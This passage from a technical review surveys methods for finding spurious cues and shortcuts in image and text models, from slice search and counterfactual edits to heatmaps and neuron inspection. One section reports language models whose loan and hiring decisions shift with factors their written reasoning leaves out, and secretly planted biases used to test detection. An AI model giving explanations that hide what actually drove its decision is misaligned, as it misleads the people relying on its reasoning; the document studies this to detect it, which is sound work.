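2. An object detector scores every image in a collection for each of these possible cues.
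3. The model under test has to say whether there is a hydrant in the images with the highest and lowest scores for each cue.
4. The method reports the cue with the largest difference in the share of "yes" answers.

If all the images contain a hydrant, the difference measures how much the cue helps the model recognise it. If none do, it measures how often the cue makes the model report a hydrant that isn't there. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as warehouses. It also reported nonexistent hydrants seven times as often in street scenes as in random images. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller commercial model, averaged 88.0% accuracy on COCO objects with the strongest cue present and 67.6% without it.

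Choosing the largest of many differences exaggerates the effect, because some differences are large by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and concluded that chance did not explain them. A harder problem is that SpurLens selects photographs without editing them. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be an unusual colour or partly hidden, so the missing road may not be the cause of the lower accuracy.

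### Proposing and editing cues in text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) make the same criticism of SpurLens in *UNMASK* and try to address it by editing the cue. In their method for text classifiers, a language model proposes cues. The method then checks whether each cue predicts a label in the data and tests whether the classifier uses it. They applied the method to BERT and to RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained model with a similar design, after training both on MNLI.

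In the first stage, GPT-4o reads small batches of sentence pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as a check for a negative word in the hypothesis. The code can then apply the pattern consistently to thousands of examples.

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and removing duplicates left 395. Another language model then checked that the code matched the description, and GPT-4o tried to repair the faulty lines, after which 301 patterns remained. Merging patterns that picked out nearly the same examples reduced these to 172.

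The next stage introduces the labels and calculates an odds ratio for each pattern and label, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A ratio of 1 means no association. With 172 patterns and three labels, some associations will appear by chance, so the method corrects for the number of tests and requires each association to recur in a separate part of the data. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns that scored best on a combination of strength, frequency and precision.

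These ten patterns predict labels in the data, but the model may not use them. A quick check uses examples that contain a pattern but whose correct label is not the one associated with it. A model that relies on the pattern should still choose the associated label unusually often. All ten patterns passed this check for both models.

The last test uses counterfactual pairs. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The original line of code checks that the pattern is gone, and the second language model checks the answer. If the edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava concluded that the model used a pattern if removing it lowered the model's probability for the associated label by more than three points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

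BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. Five of them show the range of results:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop in BERT's probability (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both models use it |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both models use it |
| Hypothesis contains a negative word | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both models use it |
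| One sentence has a word like "all", the other a word like "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | Only BERT uses it |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither model uses it |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the final test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. They are right in general, but this pattern is a weak example because it was so rare that they had only 27 pairs to test, and the drop for BERT was about as large as for some patterns that passed. RoBERTa does not use three patterns that BERT uses, which is better evidence because both models learned from the same data.

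The method also gave a negative result. On two sets of film reviews, it found patterns such as "excellent" or "terrible" that strongly predicted the sentiment label. It had enough examples to test 13 of them on BERT. Removing them changed the model's probabilities by less than one point on average, and none counted as used by the model. This result, from a single training run, shows only that BERT did not depend on these particular words. It may still use them, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment and BERT could rely on other words that expressed it.

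On online comments labelled for toxicity, both models used all ten patterns that the method selected. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, which is a serious fault in a filter. Removing insults such as "idiot" caused the largest drop, 67 points, but a toxicity filter should respond to insults, and the method does not distinguish such legitimate cues from spurious ones.

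These figures also overstate the effect of individual patterns, because the edits removed co-occurring patterns together. For BERT, nine of the ten still passed when Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from the two tasks and found that 94 kept the correct answer.

### Influences that a model does not mention

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for influences on the answer that this reasoning leaves out. They tested seven language models from 2025 on three tasks: deciding whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student.

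For each task, a language model read 30 varied applications, but not the decisions on them, and suggested concepts that might affect the decision. For each concept, it then wrote instructions for making the concept more prominent in an application and for removing it. The resulting pairs of applications were supposed to differ only in that concept. Another language model checked the edits and removed 42% of the concepts because their edits changed too much besides the concept.

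McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If the concept has no influence, approvals should switch to rejections about as often as the reverse, and the test measures whether one direction is more common than chance would explain. An unstable model whose decisions flip often, but about equally in both directions, should therefore not raise a false alarm. The method starts with a few hundred applications and adds more for the concepts that still look promising. It also uses a stricter significance threshold when it tests more concepts.

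Finally, the method discards a concept if it appears as a reason in the model's explanations in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one with the explanation that the applicant had debts, and approved the other with the explanation that good credit outweighed the same debts. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and religion appeared as a reason in its explanations in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

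Most of the influences were already known. Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring, and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black Americans. Karvonen and Marks had found both effects by hand using the same résumés. The new findings included one model's preference for Spanish speakers, although the job description included no language requirement. On loans, three models favoured applicants with better English and two favoured formally written applications. These effects were about two to five points and did not appear consistently across tasks.

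Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, whether or not it is improper. Knowing Spanish could be a legitimate advantage in some jobs, but it is harder to see why a formal tone should help someone get a loan.

The method also leaves out improper influences that a model openly mentions. It reported no influences for Grok 4.1 Fast in university admissions, largely because the model discussed demographic factors so often that the method discarded 87% of the concepts. The model sometimes cited an applicant's background as a point in their favour. A model with no reported influences may therefore still rely on improper factors.

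To test the method on known biases, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour particular concepts without saying so. The method detected 34 of the 40 planted biases (85%) and correctly identified the direction of all 34. It missed the other six because it wrongly counted related financial terms in the model's reasoning as an admission of the bias.

### Generating images to test a hypothesis

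Removing a classroom from a photograph is harder than removing a sentence from a loan application, but image generators make such image edits practical. They can also produce pictures of situations that no dataset covers.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, a system in which a language model plans and runs experiments. Given an image model and an object, SAIA can find the highest-scoring images, generate or edit images, and measure how the score changes. It continues until it can describe what the image model relies on.

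SAIA then tests this description. A separate language model writes prompts for two sets of pictures, both containing the object but only one containing the suspected cue. An image generator draws them, and SAIA compares the scores. If the two sets do not differ enough, it uses the unexpected results to form a new hypothesis. For one teddy bear detector, it first concluded that the model relied on educational settings. But pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so it revised its explanation.

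Li and colleagues evaluated SAIA on 130 image models with 18 kinds of known dependency, including colour, material, background and the gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines an ordinary object detector with a second detector for the chosen cue and lowers the object's score when the cue is missing, so the dependency is built in rather than learned in training. A bird detector, for instance, might give lower scores to birds that are not on a beach.

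SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better with each round of revision, and better than descriptions from three simpler methods. This measure is somewhat biased towards SAIA because it resembles the test SAIA uses to revise its answers. In a more independent comparison, a language model judged which of two descriptions was closer to the true dependency. When the dependency was strong, it chose SAIA's description about 60% of the time (50% would mean no difference).

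Another ten models each relied on two cues. When a model gave a high score only if both cues were present, SAIA identified both in 80% of cases. When either cue was enough, it identified both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one that explained the scores. This weakness is serious because a real model may rely on several cues that can each produce the same answer.

SAIA also reported dependencies in widely used models. CLIP gave higher scores for "teacher" to people in classrooms and for "scientist" to people in traditional laboratories. YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and did better on cyclists seen from behind or at an angle. The CLIP dependencies are hard to call improper, since an image may contain little besides the classroom to show that someone is a teacher. Relying on crosswalks would be dangerous in a self-driving car, which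 must also detect pedestrians elsewhere on the road.

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a tool that searches for spurious features without needing a hypothesis first. Detect uses StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of adjustable internal values called channels. Many channels control a single visual attribute, such as eyebrow height. Detect generates an image, selects the channels most likely to affect the classifier, and changes them one at a time. If the classifier's score falls sharply, a vision-language model compares the two images and classifies the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If the change is irrelevant, Detect labels the feature as spurious.

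By default, Detect uses the classifier's gradients to select the channels, so it is a white-box method. Its black-box version was more than 20 times slower at this step and found much weaker effects.

Chen and colleagues applied Detect to two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, that decide whether a person is wearing glasses. Both were more than 99% accurate on the ordinary test set. Of the channels that strongly affected the answer, 65% were relevant to the task in the ResNet-50, but only 41% in the transformer. The ResNet-50 responded to eyebrow height and clothing, and the transformer to lighting and the width of the face.

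Some of these effects may not be shortcuts. Dim light can make glasses harder to see, so lower confidence might be reasonable. StyleGAN's channels are also imperfectly separated, so a change to the eyebrows may slightly alter the glasses. The percentages depend on how well the vision-language model handles such cases.

### What automated searches can miss

Each method can find only failures that its data or tools can reveal. If every diseased patient in a collection had a tagged X-ray and no healthy patient did, a model that relied on the tag would make no mistakes, so slice discovery would have no errors to group. SpurLens would have no untagged images of the disease to compare. Editing or generating images can supply missing examples, but someone or something must still propose the right cue.

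Language models can propose hundreds of cues, far more than most people would, but these tend to be cues that a well-informed person might also suspect. The main cues UNMASK found on MNLI were word overlap, which McCoy and colleagues had already tested with HANS, and negation, also a known cue. GPT-4o had probably seen both described in its training data, so finding them again is weak evidence that it would find an undocumented cue. Hosseini and colleagues report that different language models propose many of the same cues, and take this as a sign that SpurLens is reliable. The overlap also suggests that switching to another language model would not find many of the cues that the first one missed.

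Similarly, SAIA's descriptions were less accurate for dependencies that run against common associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to men. Li and colleagues think the language model's learned associations may be partly responsible. Arcuschin and colleagues state that their method can test only biases that the language model proposes or that people add. Repeated runs can help a little. In five runs on the same loan task, the method found gender bias every time but a preference for better English only four times.

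Even a good suggestion must be one that the method can test. UNMASK requires a cue that a line of code can recognise, which excludes most differences of topic or style. SpurLens discards cues such as sunlight because its object detector cannot reliably find them. Most of these searches would probably miss the camera and compression traces that Ramos and colleagues studied, because a language model is unlikely to suggest them, an object detector cannot detect them, and generated images do not come from a camera.

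Detect depends less on prior suspicion, because it changes a feature first and identifies it afterwards. But it can only change features that its generator has learned to draw. For example, it could reveal reliance on the tag in X-rays only if its generator had been trained on tagged X-rays and had learned a channel that controls the tag. Li and colleagues likewise warn that SAIA may do badly on rare subjects that its image generator draws poorly.

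These methods can therefore find failures that a particular developer had not suspected, such as the microwave on an empty countertop or the loan applicant who benefits from a formal tone. They are much less likely to find a cue that nobody would think to name. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first stages of UNMASK on six groups of paired answers used to evaluate models of human preferences. In one group, none of the 95 proposed patterns predicted which answer people preferred. The method could not show whether the data had no such cues or had only cues that its code could not express.

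## Explaining single predictions with heatmaps, concepts and training examples

Explanation methods start from a prediction the model has already made, rather than from a list of possible cues, and trace it back to parts of the input, concepts or training examples. A person then judges whether the result is reasonable. Some of these methods can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, such as the hospital tag on an X-ray, but only if someone recognises the tag when the heatmap highlights that corner of the image.

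### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution method scores each pixel *i* by the gradient ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, which measures how much the output *f* would change if that pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the scores for all pixels. If a model relies on the hospital tag, the tag's pixels should have large gradients.

Gradient heatmaps are often speckled, because the gradient can differ sharply between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, makes *n* copies of the image, adds random noise *ε*ₖ to each, and averages the gradients:

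SmoothGrad score of pixel *i* = (1/*n*) Σₖ ∂*f*(*x* + *ε*ₖ)/∂*x*ᵢ

The tag should then appear as a more solid patch.

Both methods can miss a cue that matters a great deal. As Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, a gradient describes how the output varies near the input, not what produced the output. Suppose a model calculates a disease score from the brightness of a tag, *t*, and the strength of a lung shadow, *s*, both between 0 and 1:

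*f*(*t*, *s*) = 0.8(2*t* − *t*²) + 0.2*s*

For a patient with *t* = 1 and *s* = 1, the gradient is 0.8(2 − 2*t*) = 0 for the tag and 0.2 for the shadow, so a heatmap would highlight only the lung. But removing the tag would cut the score from 1 to 0.2. The gradient doesn't reflect this because the tag's effect has levelled off, and dimming the tag slightly would barely change the score.

Integrated gradients, also from 2017, avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline *x*′, often a black image, to the actual input:

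IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *u*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*u*

With a baseline of *t* = *s* = 0, the tag's score is ∫₀¹ 0.8(2 − 2*u*) d*u* = 0.8 and the shadow's is 0.2. For any differentiable model, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline, which here is 1. The scores depend on the baseline. If the tag is black and the baseline is a black image, *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero for the tag's pixels, so the tag gets a score of zero however much the model relies on it.

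### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the pixels without following a path from a baseline. It starts with the output and works backwards through the network one layer at a time. Each unit *j* distributes its relevance *R*ⱼ among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions *z*ᵢⱼ:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

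For example, if a unit with a relevance of 0.9 receives a contribution of 2 from a unit that detects the tag and 1 from a unit that detects the shadow, the tag unit gets a relevance of 0.6 and the shadow unit gets 0.3. Under this basic rule, the total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output. If the model relies on the tag, much of that total should fall on the tag's pixels. Researchers use several variants of the rule for different types of layer, and the choice affects the heatmap.

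### LIME and the huskies

LIME, which reads only a model's outputs, divides an image into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with a random selection of patches hidden. It then fits a linear model to the outputs:

*g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + Σₖ *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

Here *z*ₖ is 1 if patch *k* is visible and 0 if hidden, and copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The weights *w*ₖ form the explanation. A hospital tag would show up as a patch with a large positive weight for "diseased" if the patches separate it from its surroundings.

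LIME became well known through a demonstration with huskies and wolves. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who introduced the method, trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. They then showed ten test predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The classifier got two wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

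The experimenters planted this shortcut, although people often cite it as a naturally occurring one, and Lapuschkin and colleagues list it beside their own discoveries. The study is good evidence that a heatmap can help people notice a cue, even when they have already seen the errors it causes. It does not show that LIME can find an unknown shortcut in a normally trained model. It also included no sound model for comparison, so it can't show whether the explanations would have made the students distrust a good classifier too.

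### Concepts and training examples

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method from 2018, measures a model's sensitivity to a concept such as "hospital tag" rather than to individual pixels. It has four steps:

1. The user collects images that show the concept and random images that do not.
2. The network processes both sets, and the user records its activations at one layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept images, is the concept activation vector *v*.
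4. For each image of a class, the method calculates whether a small step along *v* would raise the score for that class.

If *a* stands for an image's activations at the chosen layer and *h* for the rest of the network's calculation of the class score, then:

TCAV score = (number of class images with ∇*h*(*a*) · *v* > 0) / (number of class images)

If a step towards "tag" raises the "diseased" score for 90 of 100 diseased patients, the TCAV score is 0.9. Users repeat the procedure with different random images and check that the score differs reliably from the scores that meaningless directions give.

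The TCAV score measures how often the concept raises the output, not by how much, so a cue with a tiny but consistent effect can score 1. The vector may also represent more than the intended concept. If the tagged X-rays come from older patients, the "tag" vector may partly represent age. The user also has to choose the concept, so TCAV tests for a cue they already suspect, much as a hand-built test set does.

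Influence functions, which researchers adapted to neural networks in 2017, trace a prediction back to training examples. They estimate how the model's loss (its measure of error) on a test example would change if someone removed one training example *z* and retrained the model:

Change in test loss ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*z*ₜₑₛₜ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, the gradients of the loss *L* are with respect to the model's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A large positive value means that *z* supported the test label. Suppose the model wrongly labels a healthy patient's tagged X-ray "diseased". To explain this prediction, the user calculates the loss with "diseased" as the test label. If the model relies on the tag, the most influential examples should be tagged X-rays of diseased patients, even ones in which the lungs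 look quite different.

A person still has to notice what these X-rays have in common, as with the clusters from slice discovery. The formula is also an approximation that works best for simpler models. In a deep network, *H* is too large to invert exactly, and the estimate can differ from the effect of retraining.

### Clustering heatmaps to find unusual strategies

Nobody can carefully inspect a heatmap for every image in a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort them. It computes an LRP heatmap for each image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size such as 20 × 20, and links each one to those most similar to it. From these links it builds a matrix:

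*L* = *D* − *W*

*W* records which heatmaps are linked, and the diagonal matrix *D* records how many links each has. The number of zero eigenvalues of *L* equals the number of completely separate groups. In real data the groups usually touch, so a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump indicate distinct groups. A person then examines examples from each group to decide whether the model's strategy makes sense.

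They applied the method to two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small local patterns. The two had similar average precision on horses, 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's often highlighted a corner of the picture containing a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse.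 Removing the tag had almost no effect on the deep network.

The researchers had found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps. SpRAy then recovered it by sorting the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horses into four groups: a horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other equestrian surroundings. Clustering the photographs did not reveal the tag, which covers few pixels. The tag probably formed two groups because its position depended on the picture's shape, so a cue that can appear anywhere might not form a clear group.

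So this well-known example doesn't involve a deep network. But SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that an inspection of heatmaps from all 20 classes had missed. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and one group of heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom borders. Padding the aeroplane pictures with random noise instead lowered the "aeroplane" score, and adding sky-blue strips to pictures of other things raised it. The border was not the network's main evidence for an aeroplane. Still, this is strong evidence that examining a model can reveal a failure nobody had suspected, because the edits confirmed what the heatmaps suggested.

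Unlike slice discovery, SpRAy can find a shortcut that always gives the right answer on the available data, because it groups predictions by their apparent basis rather than by their errors.

Heatmaps can also show that a test result is misleading. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared horse pictures with and without hurdles, and both models did better when hurdles were present, which suggested that both relied on the hurdles. But the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdle. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse head-on in mid-jump, which may be easier to recognise. The researchers did not edit out the hurdles, so the heatmaps are the main evidence for this explanation.

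### Predictions from a few pixels

Sometimes the highlighted pixels mean nothing to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) looked for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep the model's confidence above a threshold when everything else is masked. Their algorithm repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal reduces the model's confidence least. For large images, a faster version uses gradients to choose many pixels to mask at a time.

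On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, a ResNet20 was 92.5% accurate on full images and just as accurate when given only the 5% of pixels that the algorithm had kept. With a random 5% of pixels, its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. Four people averaged 19% accuracy on the images that showed only the kept pixels. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a model finds strong evidence for a class where a person sees nothing meaningful.

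On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average only 9% of an image's pixels to make a prediction with at least 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the edges. They traced the plate and the table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and lay in the sky for a traffic light.

Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the reduced images alone to check whether these pixels carry real information about the class. A new ResNet20 again scored 92.5% on reduced CIFAR-10 test images. They conclude that the benchmark contains patterns that are useless to people but sufficient for high accuracy. This conclusion may be too strong, because the original model's prediction guided the choice of pixels. A new network could infer that prediction from the arrangement of the remaining pixels.

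Sufficiency also differs from reliance, since a model can be confident with only the bamboo visible and still recognise a panda without bamboo. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% images with 94.8% accuracy, but a separately trained ResNet18 reached only 25.8% on them. Many different pixel sets seem to be sufficient for each network, so one set is a poor guide to everything the model uses. The algorithm itself can also affect which pixels are selected. Many of ResNet20's selected pixels lay along the bottom border, which Carter and colleagues attribute to how the algorithm broke ties.

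### Shortcuts in foundation models

Many developers now build classifiers on top of foundation models, large networks pretrained to produce general-purpose embeddings. A shortcut in the embedding can affect every classifier that uses it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts without first choosing a classification task. They used BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model gives two images similar embeddings. The similarity is the inner product ⟨Φ(*x*), Φ(*x*′)⟩, where Φ is the network. BiLRP divides this value among pairs of patches, one from each image, and draws lines connecting the patches in the pairs that contribute most. If a model relied on the hospital tag, lines would connect the tags on two X-rays.

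They found something similar in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. In pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients, the lines connected written annotations. A COVID-19 classifier built on the model was 88.6% accurate on a test set that drew its COVID-negative images from two collections. It made no mistakes on images from the older collection, which had no COVID-19 cases, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images from the collection that supplied all the COVID-19 cases. This shows that the source of an image mattered, but not that the annotations were the reason, since the collections differ in other ways.

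The evidence from ordinary photographs is better. BiLRP suggested that CLIP relied on a logo when it compared garbage trucks, and that all three foundation models in the table relied on people when they compared pictures of fish. Kauffmann and colleagues then tested classifiers built on each model, using trucks with an added logo and a selection of fish pictures that all contained people:

| Accuracy | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
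|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Only CLIP was clearly worse with the logo, as the explanations had suggested. When the researchers removed the internal features that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%. The fish result is less clear because the pictures with people may be harder in other ways. Even the ordinary network lost two points on those pictures, so only the larger losses, especially BarlowTwins's, suggest a particular reliance on people.

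SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn by matching different crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre is an easy way to match them. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text in the image often helps. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore put much of the blame on the training methods rather than the data.

### Removing one patch at a time

Heatmaps are easier to compare across thousands of images if a number summarises each one. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) propose such a number in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes each as a token, and the models in this study used 196 tokens per image. These models can also process fewer tokens, so a tester can remove one completely instead of covering its patch with grey, which might itself affect the prediction.

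The influence of a token is the amount by which the model's confidence in the correct class falls when the tester removes it. The method then compares tokens outside and inside a box that people have drawn around the object:

M-TSI = (largest influence outside the box) / (largest influence inside the box)

For example, if removing a patch with a watermark lowers confidence by 30 points and removing the most influential object patch lowers it by 10, the score is 3. A second measure, A-TSI, uses average influences instead. It is less suited to a small watermark because the other background patches dilute the watermark's effect.

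Kang and colleagues applied the test to three models with the same design but different training. On the 26,317 ImageNet images that all three classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.35 for DINO, which learns without labels, and 0.64 for a model trained with labels. It was 0.68 for MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. On images that at least one model misclassified, the averages were higher, between 0.83 and 0.94. For A-TSI, however, two of the three models had slightly lower averages on the misclassified images.

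The test found images where a watermark influenced the model more than the object did. But the box is only a rough guide to what is relevant. Some of the highest scores were for space bars, ping-pong balls and hockey pucks. The space-bar pictures look nearly identical to those in another class, typewriter keyboards, and the balls are often too small to see well. In one picture of a rapeseed field, the box covers only a few plants. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect an image, but it doesn't prove there is a spurious feature. The test can also miss a cue that appears in several patches, because removing one leaves the others in place.

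### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found that the output of some heatmap methods depended on neither the model nor its training data.

In their main test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones, either all at once, layer by layer from the output down, or in one layer at a time, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They explain the reasoning with the function *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, whose gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so new weights must give a new explanation. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods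 that performed badly. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

A heatmap from such a method can look convincing because it traces the edges of the object, as a simple edge detector would. It could outline the lungs on an X-ray even if the model used only the tag, so looking plausible is no evidence that a heatmap shows what the model used.

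*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the test's result depends on the images as well as the method. If a picture contains one prominent object, heatmaps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore uses images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their heatmaps differed visibly from those for a random network. This weakens the case for using the test to choose between the two methods, but it doesn't show that heatmaps are trustworthy in general, because a developer examining a real model does not know which object should be highlighted.

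Other researchers have accepted the test and designed methods that pass it. The method in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) scores patterns of different sizes as well as locations, and its heatmaps look less like the original as more layers are randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also reports low similarity after randomisation. But passing is a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong thing. Experimenters therefore also test these methods on planted shortcuts.

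### Where the evidence is, but not what it is

A heatmap assigns scores to locations in an image, so it can't show which property of the pixels there the model uses. In a picture of a cat with elephant skin, the shape and the texture occupy the same area, so a heatmap that covers the animal is consistent with reliance on either. Blur, a colour tint or JPEG compression can affect every pixel, so a model that relies on one of these may still produce a heatmap that covers the object and looks reasonable.

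Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) add in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that attribution can miss a model's sensitivity to the size or position of an object and cannot highlight a missing feature. If a model treats a missing hospital tag as a sign of health, an untagged X-ray has no tag to highlight. The aeroplane borders are a partial exception because the lack of detail had a definite location in the image.

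One solution is to divide the output among properties instead of pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues did this for a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares each product photograph with pictures of faultless products. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted real defects, but some of the relevance lay in the background for no obvious reason. The researchers added a step that converts the image into coarse and fine patterns and back, which leaves the detector's output unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to each level of detail. Much of the unexplained relevance came from very fine detail. When they switched to a smoother method of shrinking the photographs, which removes such detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the image quality had improved.

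Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) generalise this idea in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*. Their method, DictXAI, describes an input as a sum of patterns from a dictionary:

*x* = *d*₀ + Σⱼ *α*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Each *d*ⱼ is a pattern such as an edge at a certain angle, *α*ⱼ is the amount of it in the input, and *d*₀ is whatever the dictionary cannot describe. The method uses as few patterns as it can while keeping the remainder small. An existing attribution method then scores the patterns. In the simplest version, the score is the change in output when the pattern is removed:

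*R*ⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *α*ⱼ*d*ⱼ)

Schnake and colleagues applied the method to a network that distinguishes short from long QRS complexes, the sharp spikes in a recording of the heartbeat. The network was 95% accurate. Ordinary LRP heatmaps correctly highlighted the spikes but did not show how the network distinguished long from short. A dictionary of 300,000 waveforms of different widths showed that the network mostly relied on detecting wide spikes and output "short" when it found none. They inferred that noise would hide wide spikes and make the network more likely to output "short". Moderate noise did so, but extreme noise had the opposite effect. A poor recording could therefore make a patient with a heart problem appear normal.

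A dictionary can be a list that experts write or a set of patterns that an algorithm learns from data. If the experts leave out a cue, it ends up unnamed in the remainder *d*₀. A learned dictionary may include unexpected cues, but someone then has to work out what its patterns mean. The method also requires inputs of a fixed size, so it cannot yet handle raw text.

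## Looking for spurious features inside the network

A heatmap explains one prediction at a time. Other white-box methods list the features a network represents across many inputs and identify which of them raise the score for a class. A person then looks for features that should not affect that score, such as a unit that responds to hospital tags and raises the score for "diseased".

In an image classifier, the usual place to look is the last layer before the output. Each of its units, or neurons, has an activation *φ*ⱼ(*x*), and the score for class *k* is a weighted sum of these:

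*f*ₖ(*x*) = Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ *φ*ⱼ(*x*) + *b*ₖ

Neuron *j* therefore contributes *w*ₖⱼ *φ*ⱼ(*x*) to class *k*. But a ResNet-50 has 2,048 of these neurons and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so nobody can inspect every combination.

### Neurons labelled as core or spurious

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) kept only the five neurons that contributed most, on average, to each class. They used a robust ResNet-50, one trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its inputs, because neurons in such networks more often respond to things people recognise.

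For each neuron, crowd workers saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and copies of the images altered to activate it more strongly. The altered copies can show which feature the neuron responds to when the heatmap is ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, but the alteration amplified the wires. Five workers judged each neuron, and Singla and Feizi counted it as spurious if most of them thought it responded to the background or a separate object rather than the main object.

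The workers judged 1,160 neuron–class pairs and found 160 spurious. For three classes, including "space bar" and "miniskirt", all five neurons were spurious.

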